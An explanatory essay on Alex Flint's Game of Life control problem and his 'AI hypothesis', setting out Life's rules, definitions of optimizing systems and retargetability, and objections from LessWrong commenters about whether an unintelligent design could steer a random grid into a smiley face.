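# Does controlling a large world require an intelligent controller? The AI hypothesis and its critics

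## What is the control problem in the Game of Life, and what does the AI hypothesis claim?

The control problem in Conway's Game of Life is the task of steering a very large, randomly filled grid into a chosen picture by setting the starting state of one small corner. Alex Flint (2021), in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, posed it on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, and attached a conjecture that he named the AI hypothesis: any pattern able to do the job would have to work as an AI works, by perceiving its surroundings, thinking about them and acting on them. Several readers disagreed. The most detailed objection came from a commenter who writes as itaibn0, and who expects that a working pattern could be very hard to design and still show little intelligence once it runs. (In writing on AI safety, "control problem" more often means the task of keeping advanced AI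 under human control, which is a different subject.)

Flint set the problem in Life partly because its laws fit in a few lines. He also thought that people overlook how odd it is for a small thing to reshape a large one because they are so used to seeing agents in the real world, whereas they are not used to seeing agents in Life.

### The rules of Life and some of its objects

The British mathematician John Horton Conway invented Life, and Martin Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, brought it to a wide public. It runs on a square grid in which each cell is either on or off and has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. All cells update at the same moment, by one rule:

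- An "on" cell with two or three "on" neighbours stays on. With any other number it turns off.
- An "off" cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on. Otherwise it stays off.

No player intervenes after the start and nothing is random, so the starting state determines the whole future. Earlier states can't always be worked out from later ones, because different states can have the same successor. For example, a single "on" cell on an otherwise empty grid turns off at the next step, and so do two "on" cells far apart, so both states lead to the same empty grid. A cell responds only to its immediate neighbours, so no effect can spread faster than one cell per step, a limit that Conway called the speed of light.

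A two-by-two block never changes, because each of its cells has three "on" neighbours. A row of three "on" cells alternates between horizontal and vertical. Other patterns are much harder to predict. Gardner describes a five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, that takes 1,103 steps to settle. By then it has produced six travelling objects, eight blocks, four alternating rows and seven other small stable objects.

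The travelling objects are gliders. A glider has five cells, and every four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further along a diagonal. It therefore moves at a quarter of the speed of light, which Conway proved to be the fastest possible diagonal speed. People who build machines in Life use gliders as signals, projectiles and raw material, since colliding gliders can leave new objects behind.

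An eater is a stable object that absorbs a glider and survives unchanged. The best-known one, a seven-cell pattern that William Gosper found in 1971, can also consume several other small patterns and then quickly repair itself. It makes a poor shield, though, because eaters work only when the incoming object strikes from particular directions, as a participant in another LessWrong discussion, *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, pointed out.

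A region of cells set on or off at random is called soup. In an early experiment that Gardner reports, Robert Wainwright switched on 4,800 random cells in a field of 120 by 120, a third of the total, and followed them for 450 steps. The density fell to about a sixth, and 42 short-lived gliders appeared. At the time nobody knew whether such a soup would die out or stay active. Oscar Cunningham, a commenter on Flint's essay, says Life hobbyists now agree that a large soup soon settles into ash, a random scatter of small stable and oscillating objects much like the remains of the R-pentomino. A controller would spend nearly all its time among ash, so whether control is possible depends largely on whether any machine in Life can clear the ash away.

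### Life can run any computation

A glider gun is a pattern that fires a new glider at regular intervals. The one Gosper discovered in 1970 fires every 30 steps. A stream of gliders can carry a message, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other, so one stream can remove gliders from another. Builders use these collisions to make logic gates, and then whole computers.

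Conway and Gosper independently showed in the early 1970s that Life is universal, meaning that it can imitate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a finite table of instructions as it moves along an endless tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time. Conway's published proof used a roundabout scheme that stores a number as the distance to a movable block. Paul Rendell wanted something easier to follow, so he built the Turing machine itself, which he describes in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* (2011). Gliders circling in closed loops hold the instruction table. Two stacks hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of the reading head, with each symbol stored as gliders trapped between two glider streams. When the head moves, one stack releases a symbol and the other stores one. To make the tape endless, Rendell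 added two convoys of moving guns that keep building new stack cells. He reports in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life* (2014) that they build cells faster than the machine can use them.

The finished pattern is small by the standards of Flint's problem. It has 692,013 "on" cells in a box of 81,157 by 81,133 cells, according to *Fully universal Turing machine*, an entry in the hobbyists' encyclopedia LifeWiki. The corner that Flint allows the designer would hold about 1.5 × 10^30 such boxes.

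So if some computer program would amount to an AI, Life can run that program. The control problem requires a good deal more. Rendell's convoys lay down new tape in empty space, where nothing gets in their way, and Flint observes that a Life computer will fail if almost any one of its "on" cells flips to "off". Mitchell Porter, one of Flint's commenters, points out that stable circuits are enough for an AI to exist, but an AI that shapes a random environment also needs laws under which it can observe and manipulate that environment. Universality establishes only that the circuits exist.

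### Flint's set-up

The grid in Flint's problem measures 10^30 by 10^30, for a total of 10^60 cells. The designer chooses the initial state of every cell in a 10^20 by 10^20 square at the top left. These 10^40 cells make up 10^-20 of the grid's area. If the grid were as wide as the Earth, the square would be little more than a millimetre across. All the other cells start in random states, and the designer must choose the pattern before seeing them. The goal is for the whole grid to look as much as possible like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps.

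Flint calls the question of whether this can be done the control question. He means it to apply to any physics, and uses Life as his worked example.

A glider takes 4 × 10^30 steps to cross the grid from corner to corner, so the time limit allows about 10^29 successive crossings. But there are as many cells as steps, so a single small machine that visited cells one by one would have only one step for each. It would have to copy itself or work across a wide strip at once. A machine that swept the grid in strips as wide as the original corner would travel about 10^40 cells in total and could spend 10^20 steps on each cell of advance. Flint remarks that engineering in Life takes up a lot of room and that all his numbers might need to be larger.

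The picture has to cover the whole grid. The commenter Gwern suggested that the designer could more easily keep most of their own region empty, draw the face there, and seal it off behind a wall of stable objects. Flint replied that he had meant a target defined over the entire grid, just as an AI built in one room on Earth might eventually affect the arrangement of matter across the Milky Way. A face inside the designer's region would only show that Life allows patterns to be drawn in empty space.

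### Why the question needed refining

Taken literally, the control question has a negative answer, because no pattern works for every possible filling of the remaining cells. The commenter Richard Kennaway gave a simple proof. For any candidate pattern, one possible filling is empty except for a copy of the pattern, rotated 180 degrees, in the diagonally opposite corner. The whole grid then looks the same upside down. Life's rule is the same in every direction, so the grid keeps this symmetry at every later step. A smiley face looks different upside down, so the grid can never become one.

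Charlie Steiner objected more generally that the random region might contain a rival agent trying to draw a frowning face. Both objections concern fillings that almost never occur. If a fair coin flip sets each cell outside the corner, Kennaway's filling is one of 2^(10^60 − 10^40) equally likely fillings. Cunningham answered that the aim was surely to succeed with high probability, so Flint amended the question to require only that the pattern work for most fillings.

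Flint's main text defines "most" as at least 99%, and his appendix as at least 1%. Kennaway's counterexample fails under either definition, and even 1% would be a very high success rate, given how rarely a soup left to itself would turn into a face. The choice of threshold matters more for the AI hypothesis. A lower threshold lets more patterns count as solutions, which makes a positive answer to the control question more likely but also means the hypothesis has to hold for a larger and more varied set of patterns. A crude machine that succeeds one time in fifty would be a counterexample to the hypothesis if the threshold were 1%, but would not count as a solution if it were 99%.

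Some targets are also impossible to reach exactly, because some states of Life have no predecessor and can occur only as starting states. Mathematicians call these Garden of Eden patterns. Gardner sketches the argument for their existence using two five-by-five squares, one entirely off and the other with only its central cell on. One step later, the middle nine cells of both are off, and the difference between the squares has vanished. Edward F. Moore proved that wherever two patterns can merge in this way, some other pattern must have no predecessor. Roger Banks found an example in 1971, in a rectangle of 9 by 33 cells. No controller could exactly produce a target picture that contained this rectangle. Flint therefore asks only that the final state be close to the target.

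Another, simpler reason to require only a close match is that a solid black area cannot last in Life, because every cell inside it has eight "on" neighbours and turns off at the next step. To make a lasting face, one has to draw the dark parts in a stable texture, such as a field of separate blocks, and judge the likeness from a distance.

A counting argument also shows that the designer can reach almost none of the grid's possible states. The whole grid has 2^(10^60) states, and the corner has 2^(10^40). With the random filling held fixed, each choice for the corner leads to exactly one final state, so the designer can reach at most 2^(10^40) final states. Flint therefore allows the final state to approximate the target and requires the target to be simple.

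Allowing approximate matches is not enough alone to make most pictures reachable. If up to one cell in a hundred may be wrong, each reachable state matches roughly 2^(0.08 × 10^60) pictures (0.08 is the binary entropy of 1%, the standard measure for such counts). All the reachable states together match at most 2^(0.08 × 10^60 + 10^40) pictures, a vanishing share of the 2^(10^60) possible ones. Nearly every possible picture is random static, and a corner of 10^40 cells cannot hold the information needed to specify static across 10^60 cells, even roughly.

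Flint removes this obstacle by asking for a target with reasonably low Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would generate it). A smiley face qualifies because a few instructions can draw a circle, two discs and an arc at any size, and those instructions take up a negligible part of the corner.

With these repairs, the control question is whether there is a pattern of 10^20 by 10^20 cells such that, for at least 99% of the ways to fill the rest of the grid, the state after 10^60 steps is close to a given simple picture. Such a pattern would have to bring almost all the different fillings close to the same picture. A counting argument doesn't rule this out, because different states in Life often lead to the same state.

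### The AI hypothesis

Flint conjectures that any pattern that eventually controls a region much larger than the one it started in does so "by means of perception, cognition, and action that are recognizably AI-like". For Life, he describes a machine that gathers information through sensors, forms hypotheses about its surroundings and acts to achieve a goal.

A supernova starts out small compared with the space its blast passes through, but nobody would call it an AI. Flint excludes it by defining "control" to require that a pattern be able to arrange matter and energy into any simple shape. An exploding star has one kind of effect and cannot be set to produce another. This condition needs some interpretation in a deterministic world, where a given starting pattern in given surroundings has only one outcome. The natural reading is that it applies to a design, so changing only the small part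 of the controller that encodes the smiley face should make the same machinery draw a square.

The words "by means of" also require the AI to contribute to the result. Flint's corner is so large that a designer could put a simple debris-clearing machine in it alongside an idle AI. That pattern would contain an AI, but it would not support the hypothesis, because the machine would produce the result without the AI.

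### Inner and outer intelligence

Much of the disagreement is about whose intelligence is meant. In reply to Flint, itaibn0 distinguished two meanings of "it would take intelligence". Inner intelligence is the controller's own intelligence as an agent, which shows in how it responds to new situations. Outer intelligence is the intelligence needed to create the controller, which shows in the ingenuity of the design. The terms echo a distinction in AI safety between an optimiser that searches for a design and a second optimiser that arises inside the design the first one finds.

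A pattern can be hard to find without behaving intelligently. Banks needed an enormous computer search to find his Garden of Eden pattern, a rectangle of cells that does nothing clever. It took a gifted explorer of Life to notice the eater, which goes through the same few steps for every glider that arrives on the right path. For the purposes of the argument, itaibn0 also counts natural selection as a designer, so the source of outer intelligence need not be a person.

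On itaibn0's reading, which fits Flint's wording, the AI hypothesis is about inner intelligence. It describes how the pattern operates after the first step, when the designer can no longer change it. It may well be true that only someone with great skill could devise a controller, but that is not evidence for the hypothesis.

### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

The control question and the AI hypothesis are separate but easily confused. The control question is whether at least one pattern solves the control problem. The AI hypothesis is that every pattern that solves the problem does so by AI-like means.

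The AI hypothesis is a claim about every solution to the control problem, so a single counterexample would refute it. A controller that filled the grid by a fixed routine, with nothing worth calling perception or cognition, would refute the hypothesis and show that the answer to the control question is yes. A working AI inside Life would be a far greater feat of engineering, but it would settle only the control question. The hypothesis would stay open, because a pattern without AI-like workings might do equally well. To establish the hypothesis, someone would have to show that anything able to solve the problem must have AI-like workings, however it is built.

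The control problem may have no solution in Life. The commenter JBlack strongly expects that no starting pattern can withstand random surroundings. If that is right, the AI hypothesis is only vacuously true of Life, because there are no successful controllers for it to apply to, and studying Life can't show whether control requires intelligence.

All of this assumes that we can test whether something is "AI-like" without using control as a criterion. Flint suggests that, if the hypothesis is true, we might then define AI as whatever starts small and shapes a much larger region. But adopting that definition beforehand would make the hypothesis true by definition, and no discovery in Life could count against it.

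Flint's wording covers any pattern of physics, so an unintelligent controller in Life would refute the hypothesis in its general form. A version restricted to our own universe would survive, and Flint defends that version in his reply to itaibn0. He allows that a quite unintelligent pattern might succeed in Life, and says he would then want to know what makes our universe different. He maintains that in our universe, at least, nothing can influence the future in a directed way without being intelligent.

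## Why might only an agent be able to do it, and what would count as one?

Flint doesn't set out his case for the AI hypothesis as a formal argument. His essay and his replies to commenters come to something like this:

1. Most machines in Life stop working if a single cell changes. (Flint supports this with examples.)
2. The designer has to fix the controller before knowing how the rest of the grid is filled, and it must work for nearly all fillings. (These are rules of the problem.)
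3. A controller can therefore succeed only by sensing what is around it, working out what to do and then acting. (Flint assumes this.)
4. In our own universe, nothing could rearrange the cosmos into a chosen pattern without being intelligent. (Flint believes this but gives little argument for it.)
5. So any pattern that controls a region much larger than itself does so by AI-like means. (This is the AI hypothesis.)

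The evidence for fragility is good, and it isn't limited to elaborate machines like computers. Cunningham notes that a block grows back if it loses any one of its four cells, but that a single extra cell next to it can destroy it. He described it as an open problem whether any pattern can recover from a change to any single cell. (The empty grid can, but only because a lone cell dies.)

But an AI would be fragile too. An AI in Life would be a computer with sensors and tools attached, all as delicate as anything else in Life. Flint says it would have to survive being hit by gliders. A large machine in Life can move only by rebuilding itself somewhere else, so the AI would also have to perceive and think while copying itself. Richard Ngo, one of the commenters, suspected that anyone who could make an AI that sturdy could probably make a much simpler machine that draws the face.

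The weakest step in the argument is the one from unknown surroundings to the need for sensing and reasoning. Flint presents AI as a strategy that might plausibly work, which is a reason to think that an AI would be sufficient, but the hypothesis is that an AI is necessary. Ignorance of the surroundings doesn't establish that. For example, someone can dig a ditch that drains a field without knowing where on the field the rain will fall.

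Flint observes that matter is spread roughly evenly through our universe, and that a small device able to rearrange it would still seem to need something like an AI. This is an intuition about machines that nobody has built, and there are no past cases to check it against because nothing has yet rearranged the cosmos.

### Reaching a target without an agent

Flint had already written about systems that behave like the ditch. *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The target set and the basin both come from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where the target set is usually called an attractor.

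A ball in a valley is an optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from wherever someone puts it, and rolls down again if someone pushes it partway up the slope. A satellite isn't one, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to go back. A bottle cap isn't one either, because the water it keeps in the bottle was already there. The target set is therefore no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule that someone moved outside would not return.

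Flint's computing example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) to make (x² − 2)² smaller. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and later guesses climb towards 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after that kind of interference. However, this program recovers only from guesses within a limited range, its basin of attraction. If someone overwrites the guess with 100, the next one is about −3,899, and the guesses then grow in size without limit.

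Adding a robot to the valley makes the system more robust, meaning it can cope with more kinds of disturbance. If a barrier blocks the ball, a robot with the goal of getting it to the bottom can lift it over. The robot also makes the system retargetable, meaning a tiny change can give it a different target. Altering a few bits of the robot's memory might make it carry the ball to the top instead. Without the robot, no such tiny change would make the ball roll somewhere else. Flint places a tree between these two cases, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once.

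With the robot, one can also say which part does the optimizing and which part it acts on. Flint calls this property duality, and he thinks a tree lacks it. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump, but it has no separate part that optimizes the rest. He therefore treats optimizing systems as a wider class than goal-directed agents, and counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as an agent.

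The control problem fits this framework well. The target set contains all the grids that look like a smiley face, and the basin must include at least 99% of the starting grids that have the controller in the corner. Flint also requires that a controller be able to produce any simple shape, which means it must be retargetable. A solution would therefore be an optimizing system that starts small and is both very robust and highly retargetable. Flint's examples show that a system can reach a target from many starting points without containing an agent, but they leave open whether it can do so when it must also be retargetable and cope with nearly any soup.

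### A worked example in Life

Vika and Kumar, in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, turned robustness and retargetability into definitions for Life. They began by matching some of Flint's everyday examples with Life objects:

| Everyday system | Object in Life | Optimizing system? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle cap | Block | No | It stays as it is, but a disturbance can easily destroy it |
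| Satellite in orbit | Glider | No | A collision can redirect it, and it doesn't return to its old path |
| Ball in a valley | Eater | Yes | Many starting states lead to the same end state |
| Ball in a valley with a robot | A "mobile eater" that looks for patterns to consume (hypothetical) | Yes | It would cope with more situations than an ordinary eater |

Their definition of robustness places the same pattern in different surroundings, which they call contexts. To place a pattern p in a context c, one overwrites the cells that p occupies, plus a margin one cell wide, and leaves the rest of c alone. The result is a new starting state, c(p). The pattern p is robust for a target set P within a set of contexts C if, for every c in C, the grid that starts from c(p) eventually reaches a state in P.

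Let p be an eater. Let C contain every grid that is empty except for one glider on a path that the eater can handle, and let P contain a single state, the eater alone on the grid. A glider that starts 10 cells away along the diagonal takes about 40 steps to arrive, and one that starts 1,000 cells away takes about 4,000. From any distance, the eater absorbs the glider, recovers and is left alone on the grid. The eater is therefore robust for P within C, and infinitely many starting states lead to one final state. If the glider starts on a different path, it may miss the eater and fly on for ever, or hit it at the wrong place and wreck it, and those contexts are outside the basin of attraction.

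An eater reaches a target despite variation, using only a handful of cells and nothing like thought. But the definition of an optimizing system sets a low bar. Any finite pattern in Life is robust to stray cells that land far enough away and die out, so on a strict reading every finite pattern is an optimizing system. Vika and Kumar acknowledged this in a correction and called the result "not very interesting". *Defining optimization* makes the more general point that most definitions count any system with an attractor, whereas people care about optimization because it is in some way surprising or impressive. The eater therefore shows that reaching a target despite variation doesn't always take an agent, but it isn't a counterexample to the AI hypothesis, because it controls almost nothing beyond its own position and can't be set to draw a square.

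Vika and Kumar call a pattern retargetable if a small change to it makes it robust for a different target within the same set of contexts. A glider gun is modestly retargetable, since rotating it sends its gliders into a different quarter of the grid. A Turing machine is much more retargetable, because changing the input on its tape changes what it computes.

Making a pattern easier to retarget may make it less robust. If a small deliberate change can redirect it, a small accident might too. A glider that strikes the Turing machine's tape could alter the input, and the machine would then run correctly on the wrong input. A controller has the same weakness wherever it stores the picture of the face, which it has to protect for 10^60 steps.

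One of the open questions Vika and Kumar list at the end is whether, for some class of contexts, a pattern must be "agent-like" to be robust, for instance by doing something like perception. If the contexts are typical soups and the target is a picture covering the grid, this question is very close to the AI hypothesis. A proof that the pattern must be agent-like would supply the step that Flint assumes. The nearest candidates for such a proof are theorems from control theory about when a regulator must contain a model of what it regulates.

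### Defining AI by its influence

Flint defines AI by its influence, as an alternative to the usual approach of measuring intelligence by comparing what an agent observes with what it does in response. That comparison is easy for a chess program, which receives positions and returns moves, but a pattern in Life needn't have such inputs and outputs. When a glider hits a machine, some cells change, but the rules of Life don't specify whether the change is an observation or damage, or where the machine ends and its surroundings begin. Flint says that things built in our own physics generally lack clean inputs and outputs too. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay for the *Alignment Newsletter*, liked the thought experiment partly because it makes people think about how inputs and outputs would have to be built.

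The definition can be more exact for Flint's problem. Let F(a, r) be the final state of the grid when the designer puts pattern a in the corner and r fills the rest. A controller has the right kind of influence if F(a, r) stays close to the same picture for nearly every r, and becomes a different picture when the designer changes the part of a that stores the face. The second condition excludes supernovas. In principle, one could check both conditions by running the grid many times, without deciding which cells are sensors. Flint concedes that predicting efficiently whether a given pattern will meet them might be hard.

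Flint wants a definition that applies to any physical pattern because he thinks the possibility of AI is a basic fact about a world's laws. He compares AI to a nuclear reactor. A reactor is an unwieldy collection of parts, but to understand it one mostly needs to know that physics permits chain reactions. Similarly, he thinks the main thing to understand about AI is that physics permits small patterns to shape very large regions. He is also concerned that if people build such a pattern, it might determine the long-run future of our part of the cosmos, and he considers this more important than understanding intelligence for its own sake.

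In his reply to itaibn0, he went further and said that if unintelligent machines could also steer the future, he would rather study those machines than AI. On his own definition, however, those machines would be AIs. So it matters that he made the definition conditional on the hypothesis. Influence would be a convenient way to pick out AIs if every pattern with this kind of influence turned out to be intelligent, but the definition would only give a misleading name to any that weren't.

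### Trees, bacteria and the life hypothesis

Ngo's other objection is that trees and bacteria began small and have radically changed the planet. He asked whether they count as having perception, cognition and action that are "recognizably AI-like".

Flint accepts the examples and sees no fundamental difference in kind between trees, bacteria, humans and future AIs, because all of them can start small and grow in their effects. The empty space between planets and the presence of more powerful things, such as humans, have limited how far trees and bacteria can spread. He considers all four different in kind from rocks, armchairs, microwave ovens, the Mars rover *Opportunity* and the self-driving cars of 2021, none of which spread and reshape their surroundings.

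Another commenter, AprilSR, thought the condition that excludes supernovas already answered Ngo. That is a fair defence of Flint's wording, because although bacteria have changed the Earth enormously, nobody could have chosen among many possible results by adjusting the first bacterium.

Flint didn't rely on this defence. In his reply he said he had almost called his conjecture "the life hypothesis", with "life-like" in place of "AI-like". He worried this version might be too vague, or circular if "life-like" simply meant having an outsized physical effect. But he insisted that there was a substantial underlying claim, namely that one can describe open-ended intelligent autonomy in low-level physical terms.

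Ngo replied that the things Flint had grouped together differ in at least one important way, since some are intelligent and some aren't. He allowed that Flint's category might be interesting. But if the AI hypothesis and the life hypothesis are nearly the same, Flint is using "AI" in a highly nonstandard way, which Ngo expected to cause confusion. Flint answered that if he built a robot that could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium, nobody at a robotics conference would object to his calling it an AI. The only reason we don't call a real bacterium an AI, he said, is that it isn't artificial.

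Ngo has the stronger argument here. Roboticists might well accept the label, but people use "AI" loosely, often applying it to a machine because of the effort that went into building it. The hypothesis refers specifically to perception, cognition and action. A bacterium can detect food and swim towards it, so perhaps it has simple perception and action, but calling what happens in between "cognition" would be a very loose use of the word.

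An example Flint gave around the same time complicates his position. He imagined scientists engineering a mould to thrive on Mars and sending a specimen there no bigger than a small rock. Over some decades it could cover the planet. By changing its genes beforehand, the scientists could make it grow only in the northern hemisphere, or only at low altitudes. So a small change to a small object would determine what happened across a whole planet, and the mould would not need to be intelligent.

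This still falls short of drawing a face. A mould that grows at low altitudes follows the terrain Mars already has, whereas to draw a face on a flat plain it would need some way to keep track of where it was. But the mould is much closer to a controller than a supernova is. If Flint counts it as AI-like, he gives up the ordinary meaning of the term, and if he doesn't, he has to explain why a somewhat more elaborate mould couldn't draw the face.

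### Intelligence without influence

Donald Hobson, another commenter, said it would be possible to create a low-impact AI, which would be very smart but wouldn't want to affect the future much. It would be an AI by any ordinary standard but would fail Flint's test for one.

This is consistent with the AI hypothesis, which is that everything with enough influence is AI-like, not that every AI has influence. But it does count against using influence as the definition. Flint could reply that a design should be judged by the influence it would have with a different goal. If low impact is just a setting, changing a few bits might turn Hobson's AI into one that reshapes everything in reach, so the design would meet the definition after all. That reply works only for systems that have the means to act on a large scale. It doesn't cover a program that identifies faces in photographs, which Flint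 classes in *The ground of optimization* as an AI system but not as an optimizing system. Changing that program's target would only make it recognise something else.

### Which version of the hypothesis can be tested

On a broad reading, "AI-like" covers anything that starts small, spreads and steers what happens around it, so trees and mould qualify along with people. The hypothesis may then be true by definition. Suppose someone built a simple machine in Life that copied itself across the grid, removed the debris by a fixed routine and left the face behind. On the broad reading, this machine would count as AI-like and so support the hypothesis, and it's hard to think of a controller that wouldn't.

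One could give the broad reading more content by defining "life-like" independently of influence, perhaps as gathering resources and reproducing. A machine that swept the whole grid without reproducing would then be a counterexample. But Flint pointed out that a machine in Life can get things done without collecting resources, because Life has no conservation of energy. Whether controllers must reproduce is also a different question from whether they must be intelligent.

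The narrow reading takes the words "perception, cognition, and action" at face value, so the simple copying machine would refute it.

Vanessa Kosoy, who also commented on the essay, proposed a stricter standard. She argued that the pattern in Flint's problem isn't necessarily an AI, because its designer knows both the laws of Life and the odds that govern the random cells. An AI could succeed even if it had to learn the rules, or to detect regularities in the starting state that it hadn't been told about. She made a similar complaint about *The ground of optimization*. She argued that a definition that leaves out learning puts AI in the same class as pandemics and runaway global warming, which are different dangers and need different remedies.

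Kosoy's standard may be too strict, since a machine that reasoned its way through unfamiliar debris would seem intelligent even if its designer had given it every rule. But she is right that sensing alone is not enough, because even a thermostat senses the temperature and acts on it.

From here on, "the AI hypothesis" means the narrow claim that a controller must have inner intelligence. A controller that checks whether a nearby cell is on and then runs one of two stored routines counts against this claim, even if it also reproduces. A controller that has to work out for itself what an unfamiliar object is and how to respond supports the hypothesis.

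## Could a fixed design with little intelligence of its own do it?

The commenter itaibn0 sees the control problem as ordinary engineering. A rocket that hits a distant target also turns narrow control over a predictable system into a precise result, and the rocket doesn't have to be clever. The argument goes like this:

1. A large soup settles almost entirely into ash, and the ash has the same statistical make-up everywhere. The designer can't know where each piece of debris will be, but can know in advance what kinds there will be and how common each kind is.
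2. Either some machine in Life can clear ash away, or none can.
3. If one can, the method that works in one place will work across the whole grid, because the debris is of the same kinds throughout.
4. The designer can find that method before the start, perhaps with great ingenuity, and build it into the controller as a fixed routine.
5. If no machine can clear ash, a controller that reflects on the problem will fail like any other.

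Inner intelligence makes no difference to the result whichever half of step 2 is true, and itaibn0 was unsure which half is.

According to itaibn0, the pattern does not need an "inner optimizer", the kind of system that Hubinger et al. (2019) analysed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The easiest controller to design might still contain computers to track how far the clearing had got and which part of the picture belonged where, but itaibn0 sees no need for anything more AI-like.

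### How much a designer can store

Step 3 needs the most care, because a statistically uniform field can still contain many different things. The field's variety matters here, meaning the number of situations the controller must tell apart and answer differently. That number is one for a machine that can flatten everything in its path, but it is enormous for a machine that needs a separate procedure for each arrangement of debris, and the designer would soon run out of room for those procedures.

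A designer can't list a response to everything that might turn up, because there are too many possibilities. A patch of 11 by 11 cells has 2^121 possible arrangements, or about 2.7 × 10^36. The corner has 10^40 cells, so a table of all these arrangements would have fewer than 4,000 cells for each entry. A 12 by 12 patch has more possible arrangements than the corner has cells. Hard-coding is possible only if ash consists mostly of a few common objects, or if one procedure works on many objects without identifying them. itaibn0 expects a small number of strategies to be enough.

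Rare objects are a problem for this view. Something that occurs once in every 10^40 cells would still occur about 10^20 times in the grid, and the designer may not have anticipated it. The final picture only has to be close to the target, so a failure that leaves a small smudge does no harm, but one that destroys the controller or starts a spreading reaction could ruin the whole attempt. A fixed design could guard against this by sending several machines, or by having each one back off and try again. A controller with inner intelligence might do better, since it could study the strange object and work out a response. How much this would help depends on how often strange objects matter. itaibn0 allowed that some unknown kind of pattern might make the environment much more varied than it seems.

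### Machines that are possible but that nobody can make

Flint replied that rearranging our own universe would seem to take an AI, even though its matter is spread roughly evenly. He also replied that he would rather study any unintelligent machine that could do it.

itaibn0 answered the first reply by saying that our universe is uniform only at the largest scales, and that intelligence is valuable because of the diversity of things like stars, planets and raindrops. Flint had also mentioned the difficulty of "building a small device" that could do the job, but itaibn0 pointed out that this difficulty concerns outer intelligence, so it isn't relevant to the AI hypothesis.

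The answer to the second reply distinguishes a machine that is mathematically possible from one that some process will actually produce. There may well be an arrangement of matter that would reshape our universe without any intelligence of its own, but it would have no bearing on our future unless something made such arrangements at a non-negligible rate. Chance won't make them that often. Even in Life, if coin flips set the cells, any particular filling of the corner has a probability of one in 2^(10^40). If the design takes high outer intelligence, whatever produces it must be intelligent, so Flint can't avoid studying intelligence by studying simpler machines.

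This preserves part of Flint's belief about our universe. Directed influence over the future might always require intelligence somewhere in the history of whatever has it. But this requirement is weak if natural selection counts as a designer, as it does for itaibn0, because evolved bacteria and moulds then meet it too.

### If a sturdy AI is possible, a simpler machine should be too

Ngo suspected that a sturdy AI would be more than the job needs, which leads to a similar conclusion. He thought Flint's essay involved a sleight of hand, because Flint argues that the random surroundings make the control problem hard and then proposes solving it with an AI that those surroundings would endanger. Whatever protected the AI could probably protect a simpler machine too.

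Flint replied that an AI in Life is difficult to build because nobody knows how to write the software for a general AI, and surely not because of the randomness. If anything, this strengthens Ngo's argument. Building an AI to draw the face requires writing that software and keeping the computer intact among the debris, while building the simpler machine only requires keeping it intact.

A better reply would be that the AI might stay intact because it thinks. If it survived by noticing each new danger and inventing a defence, removing the AI would also remove the protection, and the simpler machine would have nothing sturdy to use. To rule this out, Ngo needs something like itaibn0's claim that the dangers are few and repetitive enough for a designer to prepare all the defences beforehand. He also needs some passive protection to exist, because an AI has to survive its first collisions before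 it can learn from them.

### Designs without an AI

Several commenters described machines that they thought could do the job, or part of it, without an AI.

Gwern first proposed a way to do the drawing. A constructor would crawl along one edge of the canvas and fire a travelling object that turns into a stable one after a set distance, leaving a pixel there. If no such object exists, two constructors could crawl along two edges and fire gliders timed to collide where a pixel should go. The constructor would follow a stored list of pixels and finally turn into a stable object itself. Gwern thought a good Life hacker could devise all this without great difficulty. Cunningham objected that the plan treats the area as empty, whereas Flint had filled it at random. Debris would stop or deflect the gliders long before they reached most of the grid. Gwern then suggested drawing only inside the designer's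 own region, but Flint's rules don't allow that. His proposal still makes it plausible that drawing takes no intelligence once something else has cleared the canvas.

Lionel Levine argued that a certain kind of "infectious Turing machine" would be enough, with no AI. He began with an easier problem, in which a program on a small part of a Turing machine's tape has to draw a large smiley face on the rest. This is easy whatever the tape contains at the start, since the machine can overwrite every square it visits. Levine thought Flint's problem was harder because of errors. No symbol on a tape can damage the reading head or the table of instructions, but in Life both are made of the same kind of cells as the debris, so a stray glider can break them.

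Computer scientists have designed Turing machines that tolerate random faults, and even recover when a burst of faults leaves the head in the middle of a long stretch of misleading symbols. But they chose rules that suited the purpose and assumed that faults were rare. A controller in Life has to work under Life's rule and is surrounded by debris from the start. Levine's approach therefore depends on an error-correcting machine that works under those conditions, and nobody has built one.

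Donald Hobson imagined a moving wall that sweeps across the grid and destroys almost anything in its path, followed by crude self-replicating machines. He compared this to the way bacteria spread. The replicators are less speculative than the wall, because people have already designed some that do nothing like thinking. As the commenter gilch noted, John von Neumann designed a programmable replicator in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule, as in Life. His cells had 29 possible states, and Edgar Codd later showed that eight were enough for a universal constructor, a machine that can build other machines from coded instructions.

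Hobson suggested hard-coding each replicator to track its position and switch on or off accordingly, which takes very little machinery. Each replicator could store its column and row as two numbers, x and y. When it builds a copy to its right, it writes x + 1 and y into the copy, and when it builds one below, it writes x and y + 1. The grid is 10^30 cells wide, which is less than 2^100, so 100 binary digits are enough for each number. A replicator is inside the outline of the face if (x − a)² + (y − b)² is at most r², where (a, b) is the centre and r is the radius. Similar checks place the eyes and the mouth. A replicator in a dark area leaves a field of blocks, and one in a light area leaves nothing. Replacing the formulas with those for a square would make the same machines draw a square, so the design would be retargetable in the way Flint requires.

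All this depends on the wall, and Hobson did not show how to build it. The wall would have to keep its shape when it hit any common kind of debris. If it were as wide as the corner, its front would be 10^20 cells long. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of damage at each cell would leave about 10^11 holes in a single advance, so the wall would also need to repair itself. Any debris it failed to destroy would then lie in the path of the replicators, which are probably more fragile than the wall.

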